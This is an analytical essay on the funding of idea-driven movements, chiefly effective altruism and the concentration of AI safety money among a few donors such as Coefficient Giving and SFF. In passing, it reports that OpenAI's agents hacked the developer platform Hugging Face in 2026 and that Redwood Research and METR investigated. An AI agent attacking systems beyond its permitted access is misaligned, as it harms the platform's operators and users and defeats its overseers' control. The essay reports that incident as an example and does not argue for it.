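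In December 2022, just after Sam Bankman-Fried's fall, Asparouhova told Patel that EA would keep going even if all its leaders disappeared. Participation in programs run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA's main support organization, fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20–25% in 2025, according to the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum*. This supports her prediction, although EA had lost only one of its big donors and Good Ventures was still funding it.

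The framework describes these networks better than it predicts how well they will do. Asparouhova built it from EA, so EA naturally fits. She doesn't say how much each part matters, and networks with parts missing have achieved a lot. She also gives no example of a network that had every part and failed on its merits, so the essay doesn't show how often having them all is enough.

The list is more useful to a donor deciding what to fund. In the early 2010s, many academics believed that zoning rules made housing more expensive, but almost nobody was organizing to change them. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, made small grants to a few advocacy groups and the first YIMBY conference, which were enough to make his employer the movement's biggest funder. Its grantees have since helped win major housing reforms in New York and California. Berger is describing his own success,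 but anyone who went through Asparouhova's list in 2012 would have noticed that housing reform had ideas but almost no organizers.

### Foundations and quiet patrons

Asparouhova thinks idea machines now do the job foundations used to do. A foundation's endowment saves it from constant fundraising and lets it commit to long projects, and its staff remember what they tried before. But foundations also have high overheads and, as she complains of the Ford Foundation, can drift from their donors' wishes. An idea machine is open to anyone who likes the ideology, and spreads through public argument. It can pay people where they already are, for example through scouts, instead of hiring them. It lasts only as long as people believe in the ideology, which she counts as an advantage. She told Patel it would be fine for a community to do good work for ten years and then wind down, though "nothing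 ever ends that neatly".

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because Good Ventures is itself a foundation. The professional grantmakers who advise it planned to hire about 70 more people in 2026. In his letter, Berger worries about becoming too bureaucratic to change course and about treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Asparouhova finds much the same faults in foundations. Moskovitz and Tuna do intend to spend all the money, so their foundation shouldn't still exist a century after it has served its purpose.

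She also allows for networks without a rich patron, since members of an online collective such as VitaDAO could in theory fund an agenda themselves. By the end of 2022 she was less hopeful, because the collectives she had looked at tried to let the crowd run everything but turned out to need a strong leader.

Patel asked her whether EA's open recruiting works better than Peter Thiel's approach of appearing on a podcast every year or two, saying something cryptic and disappearing again. She preferred Thiel's. She thinks the "Thielverse", as she calls it, is influential partly because nobody can say exactly what it is, and every interesting person she meets seems to have some odd connection to him. She said that the best funders are subtle and that "no one wants to see the Peter Thiel foundation". Thiel does have a foundation, which ran Breakout Labs.

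Asparouhova's evidence for Thiel's influence is weak, though his influence may be as large as she thinks. She works among independent writers and technologists, the people he is most likely to fund, so she would meet many of his grantees even if he had little effect elsewhere. Secrecy also makes the results hard to check. And the Thielverse has no obvious way in for a stranger, although she calls it technology's original idea machine and says anyone can join the modern kind.

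### One best way to give, or many

Until recently, Asparouhova argues, Peter Thiel and effective altruists provided nearly all of what she calls idea capital, money for people whose plans for public benefit are not startups. Charter cities, new settlements with their own laws, did not appeal to effective altruists and went years without a community to support them before the progress community took an interest. Because idea capital has come from so few sources, she calls for more billionaires with more agendas.

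Her deeper objection is to the belief that there is one best way to give. She says philanthropy is a market of ideas, and nobody expects there to be a single best startup or newspaper. Some charities are better run than others, but people want different kinds of society, and no calculation can settle which kind they should want. She borrows a distinction from Peter Frumkin, a scholar of philanthropy, between a gift's instrumental value (what it achieves) and its expressive value (what it shows about the giver's beliefs). Effective altruists care almost entirely about instrumental value. She writes that if she has to give wherever GiveWell tells her, she "might as well just pay more taxes".

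The comparison with tax is unfair, since a taxpayer can't direct money to malaria nets or stop paying when the evidence changes. Effective altruists who discussed her views mostly thought she had partly misunderstood effective altruism, but they disagreed on how much room it leaves for other giving. Some said a donor could keep one budget for the most effective causes and another for the arts. One compared being an effective altruist to being an artist, who has to make some art but can do other things with the rest of the day. In a conversation with Greenberg (2022), in *Critiquing Effective Altruism*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, similarly separated how much to give, which she considers personal, from how to use that money well, on which effective altruists have strong opinions. She also said that most of the people doing the most good are not effective altruists,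 and named the Gates Foundation and Amazon as examples of good done outside the movement.

These replies deal with the complaint about freedom, but effective altruists do still rank causes against each other. They claim less for these rankings than Asparouhova suggests. Berger says Coefficient tries to make each extra dollar do about the same amount of good within a cause, but only "sometimes" across causes. It also divides its budget between different worldviews, which it wouldn't need to do if it thought it had found the one correct ranking.

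Good Ventures, EA's largest funder, has also become one of the main backers of alternative movements. It provided $60 million of the $120 million for abundance and progress studies, and Collison and other donors contributed the rest. When Patel compared EA to a polytheistic religion that adopts other people's gods, Asparouhova replied that people whose cause EA rejects should start their own movement. Many people can now do that, but some of them will be applying to the donor that also funds EA. The number of networks is therefore a poor measure of how much choice people with ideas have.

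Cotra also pointed out that EA has moved towards helping those who cannot take part in markets, such as animals and people not yet born. They can't take part in a market of ideas either, so if donors give mainly to express themselves, these groups get help only if somebody happens to care about them. Asparouhova doesn't want to lose the donors who care. When an interviewer asked her in 2022 whether EA was overrated or underrated, she ended up choosing underrated.

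## What reliance on a few donors means for AI safety

Asparouhova wants to end the near-monopoly of effective altruists and Thiel's circle on idea capital, partly because grantees with only one or two possible donors come to see funding as a fixed sum and a grant to someone else as their own loss. Startup founders worry less when others get funded because they can approach another investor.

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, and most of its money comes from a few donors. Asparouhova has said little about it. She told Patel in 2022 that it seemed "constrained to MIRI", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that year that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem. She expected other philosophies to form as more people used AI, but couldn't say what they would be. She said Moskovitz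 had funded effective altruism for years without withdrawing, but that relying on Bankman-Fried was a risk because "the one funder disappears and everything else kind of falls apart".

In her 2022 essay *Mapping out the tribes of climate*, Asparouhova calls AI safety a "doomer industry", a field that forms around a feared catastrophe. Most good causes draw on a finite set of donors and pay below the market rate. AI safety and climate have related commercial industries, so people can earn a proper salary working on them, or move into them after getting rich, and still feel relevant to their friends in business. But those industries also draw people away from nonprofits. Employees of the nonprofit lab EleutherAI have tripled or quadrupled their pay by leaving for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Nonprofits need bigger grants to compete for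 staff, and few donors can make them.

Asparouhova's remarks suggest that a field with few donors could lose its funding suddenly, repeat its donors' mistakes, and become careful about what it says in public. These are inferences from her framework, and she has not made them about AI safety herself.

### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to the head of its AI and biosecurity work in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The other figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that Manifund, a smaller funder, keeps up to date. Many are estimates or targets.

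| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | about $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $60 million | about $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | about $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
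| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $34 million | $63 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | about $40 million | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Manifund's estimates for all the funders it lists total about $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 54% of this, down from about 72% in 2025. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, includes a second fund. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and Coefficient's 2026 share will be higher if the others miss their targets.

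Science philanthropy is much less concentrated than AI safety funding. By one count, about 200 funders give two-thirds of its money. In AI safety, Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation would together reach that share in 2026, and Coefficient alone exceeded it in 2025. Scientists who lose a donor can also apply to the NIH or the NSF, which together give far more than private funders do. AI safety has no public funder of that size. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A joint program of the NSF and the American defense research agency DARPA offers universities awards of about $1.5 million.

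AI companies' direct grants are small too. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund thinks the AI Safety Fund is now winding down. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years.

The list of funders also makes the field's funding look more diverse than it is. Moskovitz provides $29 million of SFF's $63 million this year and helps fund Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. BlueDot Impact, which has made more than 1,200 small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient, Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker. Coefficient has become less dependent on the couple. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center on philanthropy, that other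 donors provided over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025, though that figure covers all its causes.

### When a donor disappears

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund is the obvious example of a sudden loss of funding. By the end of June 2022, a few months after it opened, its staff counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its causes. By September the total had reached about $160 million. On November 10, as FTX ran out of money, the whole team resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

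There is no reliable total for the grants it left unpaid, so the $160 million shows only how much was promised. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says the collapse hurt nonprofits that had counted on the money. FTX's bankruptcy estate also sought to recover donations already paid out, and Effective Ventures, then the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

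Asparouhova's statement that "everything else kind of falls apart" was true for some grantees but not for AI safety as a whole, because Moskovitz was still funding it. This is a good argument for having a second large donor, and it also shows how much the field now depends on Moskovitz.

Regranting does little to reduce the field's reliance on a few donors. Suppose one donor gives ten scouts $100,000 each to hand out. A scout with terrible judgment wastes $100,000, but if the donor goes bankrupt, all ten scouts lose their budgets at once. If the donor has a 5% chance of going bankrupt in any year, that is a 5% chance of losing the whole $1 million. With ten independent donors who each carry the same risk and back one scout, the average loss is still $50,000 a year, and there is a 40% chance that at least one scout loses their budget, but almost no chance that all ten do.

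SFF works the same way on a larger scale. About 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give in quick grants, about $20 million in all. Applicants have about 40 people to ask, but the money comes from very few fortunes.

Organizations vary a lot in how much they depend on a single donor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 and $451,000 from SFF in the same month. Losing SFF would have little effect on Epoch's funding. FAR.AI, another research group, depends less on any one donor. Its backers, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, committed over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

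### Shared blind spots

A donor can also misjudge what to fund, even if it stays solvent. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, and a typical one now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets Coefficient move quickly, and it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. But an applicant whose idea doesn't fit Coefficient's view of the problem has to seek money from much smaller funders.

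Many of the same people also advise those funders. The manager of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program, and so does Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy. The head of the Transformative AI Fund, which makes grants to individuals and new projects, is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Few people may know the field well enough to do this work. Even so, rejections from three funders may all reflect the same opinion.

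A shared mistake about timing could harm the field. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. If that is wrong, the field will have hired for an emergency that came much later. Coefficient Giving knows this, and says most of its work is worth doing on longer timelines too. One of its teams plans specifically for a short timeline, and the others hedge. That is sensible, but one organization is still deciding how much the whole field should hedge.

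Asparouhova's prediction that more philosophies would appear has partly come true. There are now funders for cooperation between AI systems, for the welfare of AI systems, and for safety work in Asia. SFF's 2026 round had separate Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The organizers expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom track but recommended $31 million, more than through either of the others. Outside evaluators can evidently direct a lot of money in ways the organizers didn't expect. The field has more points of view than it did in 2022, but many of them still depend on money from Moskovitz or Tallinn.

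### What grantees can say

In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. According to Manifund, SFF said some of his public statements were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He kept a smaller grant that SFF had already paid. The company that runs SFF's process says it won't work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

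A donor can reasonably refuse to fund calls to violence, but "contrary to the values of SFF" is a much broader test, and other grantees now have to guess what would fail it. Because AI safety has so few large donors, a researcher who offends one has few others to apply to, so it is safer to keep quiet.

One withdrawn grant doesn't prove that anyone has kept quiet, and self-censorship is hard to observe. There is also some evidence against it. In July 2026 Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient funds, put Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, on stage with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and well-known critic of big philanthropy. The magazine disclosed the funding when it published the conversation. Reich criticized philanthropy in general but ended up recommending Coefficient.

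### What one large donor can do

The best argument for concentrated funding is that AI safety might barely exist without it. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that people found Coefficient's interest in AI "really weird" ten years ago. A committee of many donors would probably have dropped it. Berger also said that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood was one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

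Large donors can also be patient. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, a research training program. According to Coefficient, MATS takes around 100 scholars a year and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. The program admits only 4–7% of applicants, so many of them might have found such jobs anyway. But building up a supply of researchers takes years, and a funder that changed its priorities every year couldn't do it.

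Coefficient's size also matters. In 2026 it gave $160 million to start Resolution, an alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than twice the total SFF recommended in its main round this year. Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on AI teams, while the Transformative AI Fund has one full-time employee.

Smaller funders have struggled to offer an alternative to Coefficient. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced, used to give $5–6 million a year but gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Another small program, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and could fund 33. Dividing Coefficient's budget among many small funds would therefore probably make the field worse at first. The field needs a few more donors large enough to save a good organization that Coefficient has turned down or dropped.

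### The new AI fortunes

Those donors may arrive soon. Kling's figure of $37 billion a year comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Nan Ransohoff, who works at Stripe, added up three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in a company worth $850 billion is worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders own perhaps 13% of a company that was worth $900 billion, and 80% of their stake is about $90 billion. She put Anthropic employees' charitable money at $60 billion. The total is $370 billion, and she assumed donors would want to spend 10% of it each year. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the annual figure would be around $100 billion.

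Ransohoff's arithmetic, which she presents as "napkin math", is right. The spending rate matters most. At 5%, the legal minimum for a private foundation, $37 billion becomes $18.5 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich says rich people have historically given away only 1–1.5% a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since he seems to mean a share of their whole wealth, while Ransohoff means a share of money already set aside for charity. But he is right that setting money aside is easy. He worries that new donors will leave it in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich answered that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, so many could pay out nothing despite that average.

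Very little of this money has been paid out. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had paid nearly $200 million across all its programs, according to Inside Philanthropy reporting cited by Manifund. That is less than 0.1% of its assets. In Ransohoff's model, it spends $22 billion a year. The foundation is new and has approved over $750 million in grant agreements. But in June it said it was finalizing more than $130 million for "AI resilience", which includes AI safety, and by November it still hadn't published a list of the grants.

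Anthropic's founders and staff have mostly promised money rather than given it. Their shares became easier to sell when the company went public in November, but rich people have a mixed record of keeping such promises. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) says he "wouldn't bet the farm" on Ransohoff's numbers, given the record of the Giving Pledge. The crypto billionaire Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund says the money seems never to have materialized.

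Nobody knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety, or who will choose the grants. The essay *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* predicts record sums for AI safety and warns that the donors may overlook experienced nonprofits outside their own circles. Berger expects the new donors to defer to groups like his well under half the time, because the OpenAI Foundation controls about half the money and will make its own decisions. Reich thinks many of the other donors should use Coefficient. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. Giving through Coefficient lets them do all three. It also means that one set of judges chooses grants for many donors, which is the opposite of a scout program.

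### AI money and the scrutiny of AI

The new donors would not even spread the financial risk very well, because many of them own shares in the same two companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the money for checking AI systems will shrink just as the need for it grows. TNW is right if the shares fall because an AI system has caused a disaster, but if they fall because progress has stalled, there may be less to check.

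Relying on a few donors also creates a conflict of interest when a donor has a stake in the company being investigated. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI controlled the building, but Redwood was being paid through a $36 million grant from Coefficient, most of whose money comes from Facebook. If the OpenAI Foundation had been paying instead, a damning report could have reduced the value of the foundation's own assets. Everyone involved would have known this, and the researchers could have felt pressure to soften the report without being told to.

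Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although Anthropic's executives favor it and it hopes to attract more donors. When Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from companies their policy grants might affect. This precaution is useful, but it doesn't cover shares that Coefficient's donors own. The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, but few funders could afford to do that if Ransohoff is even half right.

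Donors could remove much of the problem by selling their AI shares and investing the proceeds in something else before they start making grants. A grantee's budget would then not depend on the value of the company it was investigating. Anthropic's donors can increasingly do this now that the company is public. It is harder for the OpenAI Foundation, because selling its stake would also reduce its influence over OpenAI.
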